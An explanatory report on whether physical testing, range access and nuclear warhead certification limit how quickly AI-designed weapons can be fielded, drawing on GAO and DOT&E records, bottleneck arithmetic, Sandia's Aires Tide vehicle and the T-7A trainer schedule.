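# Physical testing and certification as a limit on how fast AI-designed weapons can be fielded

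## How weapons are tested and why testing might limit AI-designed ones

Weapons testing determines whether a missile, aircraft or ship does what its designers intended and whether ordinary troops can fight with it. Armed forces test weapons throughout development and again before buying them in quantity. They run these tests on laboratory benches, in wind tunnels and climate chambers, in mock battles, and on ranges, which are instrumented areas of desert and sea.

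Artificial intelligence (AI) mainly speeds up the work done before and between tests, such as designing a weapon's shape, computing the airflow around it and writing its control software. Even if that work shrinks from years to weeks, people still have to fly the weapon, fire it, test it under vibration and certify that it is safe. Analysts disagree about how much those steps would slow the overall process. The American record can help answer this question because two US bodies publish what weapon programs did and how long it took. One is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The other is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational and live-fire tests and reports to Congress.

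### From the first component to full production

An imaginary strike aircraft that carries a new missile can serve as an example. Testing begins long before a complete aircraft is ready to fly. Engineers run the engine on a stand, put scale models in a wind tunnel, and connect the flight computers to a simulator that feeds them artificial sensor readings. They bolt a complete airframe into a rig and bend its wings with hydraulic jacks, typically to one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service. Another airframe goes through a fatigue test, in which jacks repeat the loads of ordinary flights until they add up to more than a service lifetime. A faster computer does little to shorten the fatigue test, because the jacks have to apply each load in turn.

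All of this is developmental testing, which is meant to find and fix faults during development and check that a system meets its specification. Contractors and government testers both do it to get feedback on the design before production starts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

At the same time, equipment goes through environmental qualification, which tests whether it can survive the heat, cold, vibration, shock, rain and electromagnetic interference it will meet in service. Technicians freeze and then heat a radar, bolt a missile's guidance unit to a shaking table, and expose cockpit electronics to strong radio signals to see whether a screen goes blank. A correctly designed circuit can still fail these tests because a connector works loose.

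Test pilots then fly the aircraft, starting within a small, gentle range of speeds and heights and widening it a step at a time. Engineers compare the measured loads and vibrations with the predicted ones before they clear each new step. Releasing the missile needs its own series of tests, because a missile that drops away cleanly at one speed may tumble back towards the fuselage at another. The aircraft also needs airworthiness certification, an authority's formal finding that its design is safe to fly within stated limits. It needs this even for the first flight, when the limits are tight, and the authority widens them as test data come in.

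The first big decision about production usually comes before this is over. At what the Pentagon calls Milestone C, officials decide whether to begin low-rate initial production, a small batch that gets the factory going and supplies aircraft for later tests. They are betting on whatever testers have found so far. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank, looked back at what had gone wrong in past programs and found too little testing before Milestone C, and too few test aircraft that matched the production design. Faults that only a complete aircraft in realistic conditions could reveal therefore stayed hidden, and ambitious test schedules faltered once the faults came out. (Producing a weapon while its development and testing are still under way goes by the name of concurrency.)

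In a live-fire test, testers fire real munitions at a system to see whether it survives, or fire a weapon at real targets to see whether it destroys them. The hypothetical program needs both kinds of test. Gunners shoot at fuel tanks and at wing sections with the hydraulics running, and the missile, with its warhead in place, has to destroy something similar to its intended target.

In operational testing, typical users operate a system in realistic conditions to determine whether it works in combat and whether its crews can keep it working. For an aircraft, squadron pilots fly missions against a mock enemy, and ordinary mechanics repair what breaks. The aircraft traditionally come from the low-rate production batch. For major programs, DOT&E must by law approve the test plans. A DOT&E briefing (2011) compared operational testing to an open-book exam that ends in a grade.

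Officials use that grade to decide whether to start full-rate production. At about this stage the aircraft reaches initial operational capability, meaning some units have it in a minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. Any later change starts a smaller round of the same work, including regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything that worked.

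In practice, these stages overlap. Live-fire shots at single components can start early, and developmental and operational testers can share flights and data, which may shorten the dedicated operational test at the end.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the average time from program start to initial capability at just over 12 years, up from ten in 2019. Among the Pentagon's 75 major acquisition programs, the 43 that have reached initial capability took 132 months on average, and 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to take 149. The 12-year average leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date, and GAO expects it to rise.

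The twelve years include testing, but also waiting for money, setting up factories and maturing technology that was not ready at the start. The F-15EX, a new version of a fighter from the 1970s, entered a fast-track scheme with mature technologies and moved to full-rate production within five years. The program to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also began on a fast track, but now expects to need 14 years to reach initial capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) chiefly blames a habit of committing money and fixing requirements before anyone knows whether the product will work, and calls the result a "fail slow" approach.

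### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

The bottleneck argument is that speeding up design does little for the total once other steps take most of the time. Its usual form comes from computing, where the engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a job that they can share. Let p be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole then runs S times faster, where

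S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If design takes a third of the program's time (p = 1/3) and AI makes it ten times faster (s = 10), the denominator is 0.667 + 0.033 = 0.7. The whole program then runs 1.43 times faster, so a 12-year program takes 8.4 years. If design took no time at all, S would be only 1.5 and the program would take eight years. These results depend on the assumption that design takes a third of the time. With p = 2/3, the same tenfold gain makes the whole program 2.5 times faster, with a ceiling of 3.

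Amdahl's formula treats design and testing as separate blocks of time, and in a weapon program they are tangled together. A flight exposes a fault, engineers trace the cause and change the design, and the aircraft goes back for another try. A loop describes this better:

T = D + n(Q + E + A + R)

Here T is the total time and D is the time spent on the initial design. The design then goes through n cycles, each made up of a wait for a range (Q), the test itself (E), analysis of the results (A) and redesign (R). The table covers only the cycles. Its figures are in months and are invented, only to show how the terms interact.

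| Illustration | Wait (Q) | Test (E) | Analysis (A) | Redesign (R) | One cycle | Five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 14 | 70 |
| Analysis and redesign ten times faster | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, with the wait halved | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 19.5 |

In this illustration, AI shortens the testing phase much more than in the Amdahl example, because nine of the fourteen months in each cycle are engineering work. A tenfold speedup is optimistic for redesign, which includes making and fitting the changed part. After the speedup, the wait for a range takes up four of the remaining 5.9 months, so the next large saving has to come from shortening that wait. A second range or a night shift could halve it without any use of AI.

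AI could also lower n. If simulation caught two faults that would otherwise have taken a cycle each to fix, the loop would run three times instead of five, and would take 17.7 months with the old wait or 11.7 with the shorter one. A sounder first design would also lower n, as would software that finds several faults in the data from one flight or picks the flight most likely to expose one. But n might rise if the design is unlike anything that has flown, because engineers and AI models would have no data on similar designs to base their predictions on, and the first flights may reveal more unexpected faults. Even a perfect design needs one full test to confirm that it works.

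The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has reviewed late programs more than once, and its findings suggest that the faults found in tests have caused more delay than the testing itself. Its 2011 review of 41 programs with significant delays found performance problems in developmental testing in two-thirds of them. In more than half of the 41, full-rate production had slipped by over two years. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) covered 115 programs, Inside Defense reported at the time, and concluded that "it is not testing per se that causes a delay" but the fault that a test reveals. It sorted the causes of delay into five groups: difficulty conducting the tests, performance problems found in developmental testing, performance problems found in operational testing, funding or management problems, and problems with manufacturing, software or integration.

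Some delays are unrelated to testing. Full-rate production of MEADS, an air-defence system that the United States developed with Germany and Italy, slipped by 11 years between 1998 and 2010. DOT&E (2018) attributed the slip to manufacturing and to funding and management problems, some of which arose when the three governments moved money to later years.

The recorded delays therefore came more from the number of cycles through the loop and the work of redesign than from waiting for ranges or running tests. That favours AI, which can reduce both the number of cycles and the redesign work. But the evidence has two weaknesses. DOT&E had an interest in clearing testing of blame, at a time when Congress was expected to take up the office's independence. A count of delays also misses any waiting that the schedule already allowed for, so a program that books a range eight months ahead and gets it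 on the day reports no delay. Another edition of DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* does list range availability among the problems of conducting tests, and it would matter more if the other steps became ten times faster.

### Who expects testing to hold AI back

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy aerospace engineering duty officer, argues most directly that testing will limit AI-designed weapons. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do whatever a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. He says skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage of weapons development. Once AGI makes it abundant, he expects laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that carry data back from combat to be the scarce resources. He writes that without enough testing capacity, the speed at which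 America can develop new weapons "has an inherent limit".

Lavelle thinks AI could shorten the cycle of military innovation from decades to weeks, and money can raise the limit he describes. He wants the Pentagon to expand its test facilities now, along with factories that can switch quickly between designs. He also wants it to buy cheaper weapons with shorter lives, so that the forces can replace them as designs improve.

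Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives such limits far less weight. In the essay series Situational Awareness, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, to make decades of military progress quickly. He compares this to living through all of the 20th century's military technology in under ten years. To show the advantage of a 20- or 30-year lead in technology, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He grants that unknown frictions could slow this progress, but thinks a decisive advantage would not require "godlike advances". He also expects robots to take over factory labour, which would ease part of the shortage that worries Lavelle.

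But the coalition won that war with equipment its units already had, so Aschenbrenner's comparison requires a lead in fielded weapons. If AI made the path into service only 1.5 times faster, a two-year head start in AI would be worth about three years of progress at the old pace, far short of 30. The calculation does not apply to everything on his list. For example, hacking that cripples an enemy's forces requires no wind tunnel or flight tests.

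MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a more detailed reply to the bottleneck argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which discusses technology in general. They think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade, though progress will be fastest in fields like mathematics that advance by reasoning or simulation, and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time. They accept that the need for equipment, and for experiments that must be run in sequence, will slow progress. But they argue that simulation could often replace experiments, and that AI would make research labour so abundant that it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of it to design the most useful experiments. The rewards would also attract money for more equipment, so that researchers could run more experiments in parallel and later have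 robots run them. Applied to weapons, these arguments imply fewer test cycles, more learned from each test and a shorter wait.

Much of the dispute depends on one difference between MacAskill and Moorhouse's model and Amdahl's, which is that theirs lets extra thinking make up for missing equipment indefinitely. To allow for physical limits, they combine cognitive labour C with physical labour and equipment P, as C^0.7 × P^0.3, basing the 0.7 on labour's share of US research spending. If P stays fixed and C grows a thousandfold, the combined research effort rises about 126 times, and it keeps rising without limit as C grows. In Amdahl's formula, p = 0.7 limits the speedup to about 3.3 times. The 0.7 is a share of spending in the first model and a share of time in the second, so the two results are not directly comparable, but only Amdahl's formula sets a ceiling.

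In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher version in which progress has to wait for experiments done in series. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort makes technological growth about 13 times faster. This is only slightly above the tenfold speedup they need, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once they allow for ideas getting harder to find. They also argue that fast fields can make up for slow ones because overall progress is an average. That argument applies poorly to a single weapon, because an aircraft can't enter service while its wing is still undergoing fatigue tests, however good its software is.

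A navy that needs decades to design, test and build a submarine would have little chance to respond if AI greatly sped up undersea sensing. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes such sensing advance ten times faster. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that boat's life. However, the new sensors would have to pass tests at sea before they threatened anyone. Pruet and colleagues stress that there are still very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They also interviewed Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who thinks that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well those forces assimilate it.

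In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) likewise think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They still regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. For example, a doubter who is told that AI will soon cure most diseases may answer that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but consider this only the "starting point" for asking whether trials can become faster and what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer.

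The same approach suits the test-and-fix loop, where some delays are harder to shorten than others. Fatigue testing takes months however well it is managed. The wait for a test range depends on budgets and staffing, and Congress could change the law that requires operational tests.

### How much testing programs do by computer

GAO's July 2026 assessment shows how far weapon programs have moved towards testing by computer. GAO asked 48 programs about digital engineering, which means designing and managing a system through linked computer models instead of separate documents. Four said they were developing or planning a full digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system that is kept up to date with data from that system. These were an Army assault aircraft, a set of missile-warning satellites, the Navy's MQ-25 drone and its next attack submarine. Four more planned a twin without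 real-time data. Seven had or planned a digital thread, a linked record that follows a system's data from design through production.

The answers on testing show the same pattern. Four of the 48 programs had started testing, or planned to test, a complete digital prototype in a simulated operational environment. A physical trial made sense for 41 of the programs (most of the others were satellites), and at least 30 of those had tested or planned to test a complete physical prototype in its operational environment. Only five of the 41 planned to connect that prototype to a digital twin or digital thread.

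The count of digital twins is low partly because GAO defines the term strictly. It counts only models that receive data automatically and in real time, so a program can simulate a great deal without having a twin. The MQ-25's current twin gets its data from manufacturers every quarter, but GAO included the program because it has documented plans for an automatic feed. The definition does not explain why the count of digital prototypes is equally low.

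Cost is one reason for the slow uptake. The Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability, a ground-based air-defence program, has not decided whether to build a digital twin. Its staff told the auditors that they would have to pay upfront for tools, data systems and specialists, keep the model accurate, and agree with contractors on who owns the data. The rules also require little. Programs that began before 21 December 2023 need not use digital engineering. In its 2025 review of testing, GAO found that Pentagon policy for the two acquisition routes that take most of the weapons budget largely left out digital twins, iterative testing and the early involvement of testers. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

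Even the programs that have gone furthest with models use them together with physical tests. The Army's XM30 infantry fighting vehicle program plans to link all its physical test data and simulation results to a digital twin of the vehicle before a test called the Production Prove-out. A twin like that may let engineers skip some later cycles of the loop, but they still need the early ones, because only measurements from a real vehicle can show them where the model is wrong.

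## An AI-designed test vehicle and the certification of US nuclear warheads

Unlike most weapons, American nuclear warheads stay in service for decades without undergoing their most realistic test, a nuclear explosion. The United States last exploded one in 1992, and its weapons laboratories have since vouched for the stockpile using simulations, smaller experiments and unarmed flights. Warheads are a good case for judging whether computers can replace physical tests, because the laboratories have had more than thirty years and some of the world's fastest computers to work on the problem. In 2026 the laboratories also flew a test vehicle that AI had helped them design, and the official who oversees them presented it as a step towards fielding new nuclear weapons quickly.

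### Aires Tide, from design to drop

The test vehicle, Aires Tide, is an 11-foot cone shaped like a reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. It carries instruments instead of a warhead. According to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026), it measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and a manufacturing centre in Kansas City worked on it. All four are sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for warheads.

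Work began in October 2025. The engineers connected an AI model from OpenAI to the simulation programs they already used. In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, gives the example of a structure that must hold the payload in place without heating up as the vehicle passes through the atmosphere. An engineer sets that goal, and the AI runs the models, compares the results and offers a choice of designs. Engineers used to set up each run by hand. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, modelled heat flow and vibration. The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power connections.

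In January the laboratories printed a first version in carbon-fibre composite. They also made smaller versions, and printed the final 11-foot cone in Inconel, a nickel-chromium alloy that keeps its strength when hot. They divided the cone into seven pieces that nest inside one another, so one machine could print them all at once. The job took less than six days. Commercial firms had not been able to print the fuselage at the size and speed the team needed.

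By March 2026 the team had designed, built and tested several vehicles, work that Sandia says would normally take about two years. Those tests were presumably done on the ground, in places like Sandia's wind tunnels, because the drops did not happen until May.

Accounts of the drops differ. Sandia reported one drop, of a half-scale version, on 19 May. NNSA (2026) reported two flight tests in May, from 32,000 feet, and did not mention that the vehicles were smaller than the full-size cone displayed on the National Mall in Washington. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team took two smaller versions to Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range in Utah, released them from a hydrogen balloon at about 32,000 feet, and recovered one. So there were probably two drops, both in May and both of scaled-down vehicles, and Sandia's announcement covered only one of them. Aerospace Testing International repeated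 both counts and gave no date for the second drop.

NNSA announced that the result was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than "traditional manufacturing", which it did not define. By Sandia's own figures, the gain in speed was smaller. Going from two years to five months is a factor of 4.8. If the usual two years includes a flight, the comparison is with the seven and a half months or so from the start of October to the drop on 19 May, and the factor is 3.2. The sevenfold figure may refer only to making the vehicle, since Deborah Frincke, a deputy director of Sandia, cited the fifteenfold figure when she spoke of producing vehicles "in weeks". Turner says the laboratories have records of similar work for comparison, but the announcements did not include them.

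It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from AI. The project used a new printing method, and it was the flagship demonstration of the Genesis Mission, President Trump's program to link the national laboratories' supercomputers through AI. Flagship projects usually get computer time and management attention sooner than ordinary two-year projects do.

### What a balloon drop can test

A vehicle that falls from a balloon can gain only so much speed. Without any air resistance, a drop from 32,000 feet (9,750 metres) would end at

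v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 9,750) ≈ 437 metres per second

which is about 1.3 times the speed of sound. The real vehicles fell more slowly than that, because the air held them back. A warhead from a long-range missile reenters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres per second, or 16 times faster. Energy of motion grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the warhead arrives with about 250 times as much energy. The rate at which air heats the surface grows roughly with the cube of speed, a factor of about 4,000 in air of the same density. Even at 437 metres per second, the air striking the nose would warm by less than 100°C.

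The drops therefore could not show whether the design survives reentry heat, one of the two problems that the team had used AI to work on (the other was mechanical stress). They could show that the printed structure held together, that the vehicle left the balloon cleanly and fell stably, and that the flight controls and radio link worked. The sensors recorded shock and vibration, but those readings do not carry over directly to a full-size vehicle at full speed. A half-scale copy in the same material vibrates at about twice the frequency of the original, and air at reentry speeds shakes a vehicle much harder than air near the speed of sound.

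Reentry also involves processes that hardly occur in a slow fall. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's simulator, Sora, models the chemistry of air at hypersonic speeds (more than five times the speed of sound), ablation (the wearing away of the heat shield), heat transfer, the flexing of the structure, weather and cloud droplets (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2023). Ground laboratories cannot reproduce the hottest of these conditions. NNSA is funding a $16 million university centre, which the University of Utah has joined, to predict them by computer (University of Utah, 2025).

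Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator, not meant for production. If the method holds up, it may first benefit testing, because the vehicle is test equipment. Laboratories that can print an instrumented cone in weeks can fly more of them and accept losing a few. That would shorten the time spent making each test article in the test-and-fix loop. It would not shorten the wait for a rocket and a range, though Turner's team is looking into printing vehicles at the range.

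### Williams's case for quick new weapons

In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, calls for his agency to devise "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, soon enough to affect what adversaries decide. He writes that the United States has long wanted to be able to answer a surprise quickly with a new weapon, but thermonuclear warheads take years to develop. He argues that a rival has less reason to seek an advantage with a novel weapon if it knows that America can quickly field one made to order. He denies that this is an arms race and calls it a capabilities race. When NNSA unveiled the vehicle, he told Fox News that the country was in an AI capabilities race with China, and he compared the achievement to the Manhattan Project.

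Williams concedes that no single solution will remove the tension. He presents Aires Tide as a proof of concept that AI and 3D printing together can produce solutions in a fraction of the usual time and cost. He also distinguishes designing warheads, where he thinks AI can help, from deciding to use them, which is up to the president alone.

His deterrence argument depends on both rivals and American commanders believing that a weapon developed in a hurry would work. Aires Tide gives little evidence on whether one would, because it contained no nuclear explosive and no one had to certify it for the stockpile. It does support the claim that AI can speed up laying out sensors, shaping a structure and making a metal shell. Such work is a real part of a weapon program, and Sandia does a great deal of it, but a new warhead would also need nuclear parts, which the laboratories would have to certify.

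### Certifying a warhead without exploding one

The oldest evidence that the laboratories use is the record of past explosions. The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, against 715 by Russia and 45 by China, according to the Hoover Institution. Scientists run their simulations on designs that exploded decades ago and check whether the programs reproduce what the instruments recorded. When a program does so for many old tests, they have grounds to trust it for a warhead close to those designs. (The general rules for deciding when to trust a model come up again with the F-35's combat simulator.)

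New experiments provide data missing from the archive, such as how materials behave after forty years in storage. The laboratories use powerful lasers and X-ray machines, and in Nevada they conduct subcritical experiments, which subject plutonium to high explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), NNSA uses these experiments and computer modelling to keep the stockpile reliable without nuclear tests.

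Flight tests cover the rest of the weapon. NNSA replaces the warhead in a bomb or missile with an instrumented substitute, then drops the bomb or launches the missile in conditions close to real use. The main purpose is to collect data on reliability, accuracy and performance (NNSA, 2022). In November 2025 the Air Force fired a Minuteman III missile taken from its base in Wyoming, carrying one unarmed reentry vehicle full of telemetry equipment, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

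People still have to draw a conclusion from all of this. A law that Congress passed for fiscal year 2003 requires the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which would fire the weapons, to give their own assessments of the stockpile each year.

The system is the best historical example of MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that simulation and well-chosen experiments can replace an expensive test. But it took decades and a lot of money to build, and it has mainly been used to keep old designs working. The laboratories' earlier experience with new designs was less reassuring. In a 1987 report to Congress, George Miller and two other Livermore physicists wrote that about a third of the warhead designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. Their colleague Ray Kidder replied that most of those problems arose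 in warheads that had not been adequately tested before deployment. Either way, explosive tests had found or settled problems that designers had missed, though the simulations of that period were far cruder than today's.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories judge whether a warhead will work by comparing a margin, M, with its uncertainty, U. M is the gap between how well a part should perform and the minimum it must achieve for the next step to happen. U is how far off the estimate of M might be. If M/U is well above 1, the part should work even if the errors all go the wrong way, but a ratio close to 1 leaves little room for a mistake.

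An invented example in arbitrary units shows how this works. Suppose that one stage must deliver at least 100 units to set off the next, and that the best estimate is 130. The margin is 30. The simulation could be off by 12 units, and differences between one manufactured copy and another add 9. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

U = √(12² + 9²) = 15

so M/U is 30/15, or 2. The table applies the same sum to three other cases.

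| Invented case | Best estimate | M | Simulation error | Manufacturing error | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design close to past tests | 130 | 30 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 2.0 |
| The same design after ageing | 120 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 1.3 |
| New design, larger margin | 145 | 45 | 40 | 9 | 41 | 1.1 |
| New design after more experiments | 145 | 45 | 20 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |

The new design has 50% more margin than the old one, but it starts as the weakest case in the table. Its designers have no explosion of a similar device to check the simulation against, so they must allow for a larger error. More experiments can reduce that error, so a new design might be certified without a nuclear test.

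AI could help with both numbers by searching a huge number of designs for those with generous margins and by picking the experiments that would reduce the error most. However, a search that rewards margin alone may drift towards unusual designs, for which the archive is least useful and the simulation is most likely to be wrong. The laboratories could instruct the AI to stay close to tested designs, but this would give up much of the novelty that Williams hopes for.

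U includes only the errors that someone has thought of, and more computing does not remove this weakness in the ratio. If a new manufacturing process leaves a flaw that no model represents, M/U can look adequate even though the part fails. Setting U for a design that no one has ever fired depends partly on expert judgement.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the 2000s the United States tried to certify a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and put it into service without a nuclear test. Cold War designers had packed as much explosive power as they could into a small, light warhead, which left thin margins. The new warhead was meant to be heavier in return for wider margins, and to be easier to make and harder to misuse. In March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design over one from Los Alamos, partly because Livermore's was closer to devices that the United States had already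 exploded.

NNSA then had JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, review the certification plan. JASON reported in September 2007 that certification without a nuclear test was not yet assured and that the plan needed further development. It found that substantial work remained on the physics of the new safety and security features. It asked for stronger independent review and for more experiments and analysis on how the warhead might fail and how new manufacturing processes might affect its performance.

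JASON did not rule out certification, and the laboratories knew how to do most of the work it requested. Congress eliminated the program's funding for the following year, and the Obama administration dropped the program in 2009, so no one found out whether that work would have been enough. JASON's doubts matter for AI because they concerned a design meant to be easy to certify, with wide margins and similarities to tested designs.

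JASON was much more confident about existing warheads. In a 2009 study of refurbishment programs, it concluded that the laboratories could use methods like those already in use to extend the warheads' lives for decades, with no expected loss of confidence. The laboratories had similar computers and the same archive in both studies. The main difference was how far the warhead departed from what the country had already tested.

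### The W93 and the Atrax flight

NNSA's next attempt at a new warhead, the W93, is for submarine-launched missiles and is the first new American nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. The agency says that the key nuclear components will be based on designs that the United States has already deployed or tested, and that certification will not require a nuclear explosion. It has planned to produce the first W93 in the mid-2030s, about fifteen years after the program began. Using AI to design brackets and housings faster would save only part of that time.

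The W93's non-nuclear parts still have to survive the flight. Sandia recently launched a rocket test in Hawaii, called Atrax, to find out how roughly reentry would shake them. A three-stage sounding rocket, which climbs into space and falls back without orbiting, carried an instrumented reentry vehicle. Sandia Lab News' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* explains that a flight was necessary because the force of the air and the response of the vehicle's structure affect each other during reentry in ways that are hard to reproduce on the ground.

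Most such flights carry vibration sensors only on the inside. Atrax also measured the changing air loads on the outside. With both sets of data, engineers can work out where a wrong prediction comes from. If the outside loads match the model but the inside vibration does not, for example, the fault probably lies in the model of the structure. Engineers are now comparing the data separately with their thermal, fluid and structural models. The flight reduces U in the M/U ratio for the parts inside about two years before the W93's first scheduled flight test, while changes to those parts are still cheap.

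Atrax took about 18 months from funding to flight, which Sandia considers quick. This was partly because the vehicle did not have to look like the weapon the Navy will eventually carry. The team reproduced only the features that mattered for the measurements and did not worry much about accuracy. The team still had to make a new vehicle, a new separation system and a three-stage rocket work together.

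Aires Tide took five months to design and build, but it was dropped from a balloon. Atrax took 18 months and returned data from reentry. If AI and 3D printing had produced the Atrax vehicle in a few weeks, the flight might have happened sooner, but Sandia has not said how much of the 18 months was spent on the vehicle and how much on the rocket, the range and launch preparations. That breakdown would be better evidence of the limits on AI than the sevenfold speedup is.

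In both projects, testers also found ways around a slow step. Atrax gave W93 engineers real data years before a full test could have. A laboratory with cheap printed vehicles and regular rocket launches could repeat this several times during a single warhead program, improving its models each time. It would learn a good deal about fuses, batteries and heat shields from these flights, but nothing new about the nuclear explosion.

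### Whether the United States will test again

An explosive test would be the most direct way to settle doubts about a new warhead. Whether to conduct one has been a political question since October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Defense Daily reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said the order meant tests of the other parts of a weapon, without a nuclear explosion.

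The administration has not ruled out explosive nuclear tests. In August, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, had defended preparations to resume them. Yeaw cited suspected secret testing by China and said the United States would also pursue arms control. According to Salem, Wright had said in May that there was no need for explosive tests, though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still choose to hold them. At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, Williams told senators that he would not recommend testing and that the decision would be made above his level, according to the Arms Control Association.

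Congress has done little to settle the question of underground nuclear testing. US law bars such tests unless another country has conducted one since 1996. According to The Washington Times (2025), this exception already allows them because North Korea has tested six times. In 2026, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reported that some Republican Senate offices had considered a measure to improve readiness for extremely low-yield tests, but that the committee working on the defence bill took up no amendments on testing.

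By October 2026 the United States had still not resumed explosive nuclear testing. On 30 September NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment was aimed at the kind of test that China is alleged to be hiding (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). A week later, Washington was reported to be pressing Beijing to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). According to RT, a Russian state outlet, Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium on testing and said that Moscow still observed the moratorium.

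The US government aims to be able to conduct a nuclear test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. CSIS's *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?* notes that NNSA has not requested separate funding for test readiness since 2010. A warhead that AI designed in a month could go untested for two or three years, unless the country had prepared the test site in advance.

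Most specialists who have commented think resuming nuclear tests would hurt the United States. A former second-in-command of NNSA wrote in Just Security that there is no technical or strategic reason to resume. Experts who spoke to Losey (2025) expected other countries to start testing too and use the tests to catch up. The Hoover Institution cites a National Research Council finding that very small nuclear tests would add little to what American laboratories can already learn by other means, but might somewhat benefit China, whose archive of tests is less than a twentieth the size of the American one.

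These judgements mostly concern the present stockpile and closely related warheads, and are weaker for the made-to-order weapons Williams has in mind. If AI proposed a warhead unlike anything in the archive, the laboratories could spend years on experiments to reduce the uncertainty, ask the president for a nuclear test, or choose a more familiar design. Only the last option would be quick, and it would leave AI with much less to contribute.

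## The T-7A trainer, designed digitally and produced before testing ended

Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed the T-7A Red Hawk to replace the T-38, the jet American pilots have trained in since the 1960s. They used digital engineering and did not claim that AI designed the aircraft. The case is still a useful precedent because Boeing used computers to shorten the design stage, as others now hope to do with AI, and eight years of public records document the later stages. No law or political dispute stops the US Air Force from testing the trainer, so it can fly the T-7A as often as money, weather and spare parts allow.

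### Thirty-six months to a first flight

In May, Boeing repeated on its website its claim that the T-7A went from firm concept to first flight in 36 months (Jackson, 2026, *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production*). Suppliers drill the holes in each part so precisely that workers can fasten the parts together without drilling by hand. According to GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), Boeing officials said this cut assembly hours on the test aircraft by 80%. Aviation Week reported in 2021 that workers joined the front and rear of the fuselage in less than 30 minutes, a job that normally takes 24 hours.

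However, that first flight took place in late 2016, nearly two years before the Air Force awarded Boeing a $9.2 billion contract for 351 aircraft and 46 simulators. The aircraft was one of two prototypes Boeing had built in anticipation of the program. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, which covers fiscal year 2025, describes the prototypes as "substantially different" from the five test aircraft the Air Force later ordered. DOT&E will not use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation. The 36 months therefore show how quickly Boeing could fly a demonstrator.

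The table shows what has happened to the schedule since the contract. (The US fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2029 begins in October 2028.)

| Event | 2018 baseline | Plan of January 2023 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production decision (Milestone C) | December 2023 | February 2025 | Approved 23 April 2026 |
| End of developmental testing | – | August 2024 | Most by April 2028, the rest by May 2029 |
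| Start of operational testing | – | January 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
| Full-rate production decision | September 2025 | January 2027 | Fiscal 2029 |
| Initial operational capability | March 2026 | January 2027 | Autumn 2027 |

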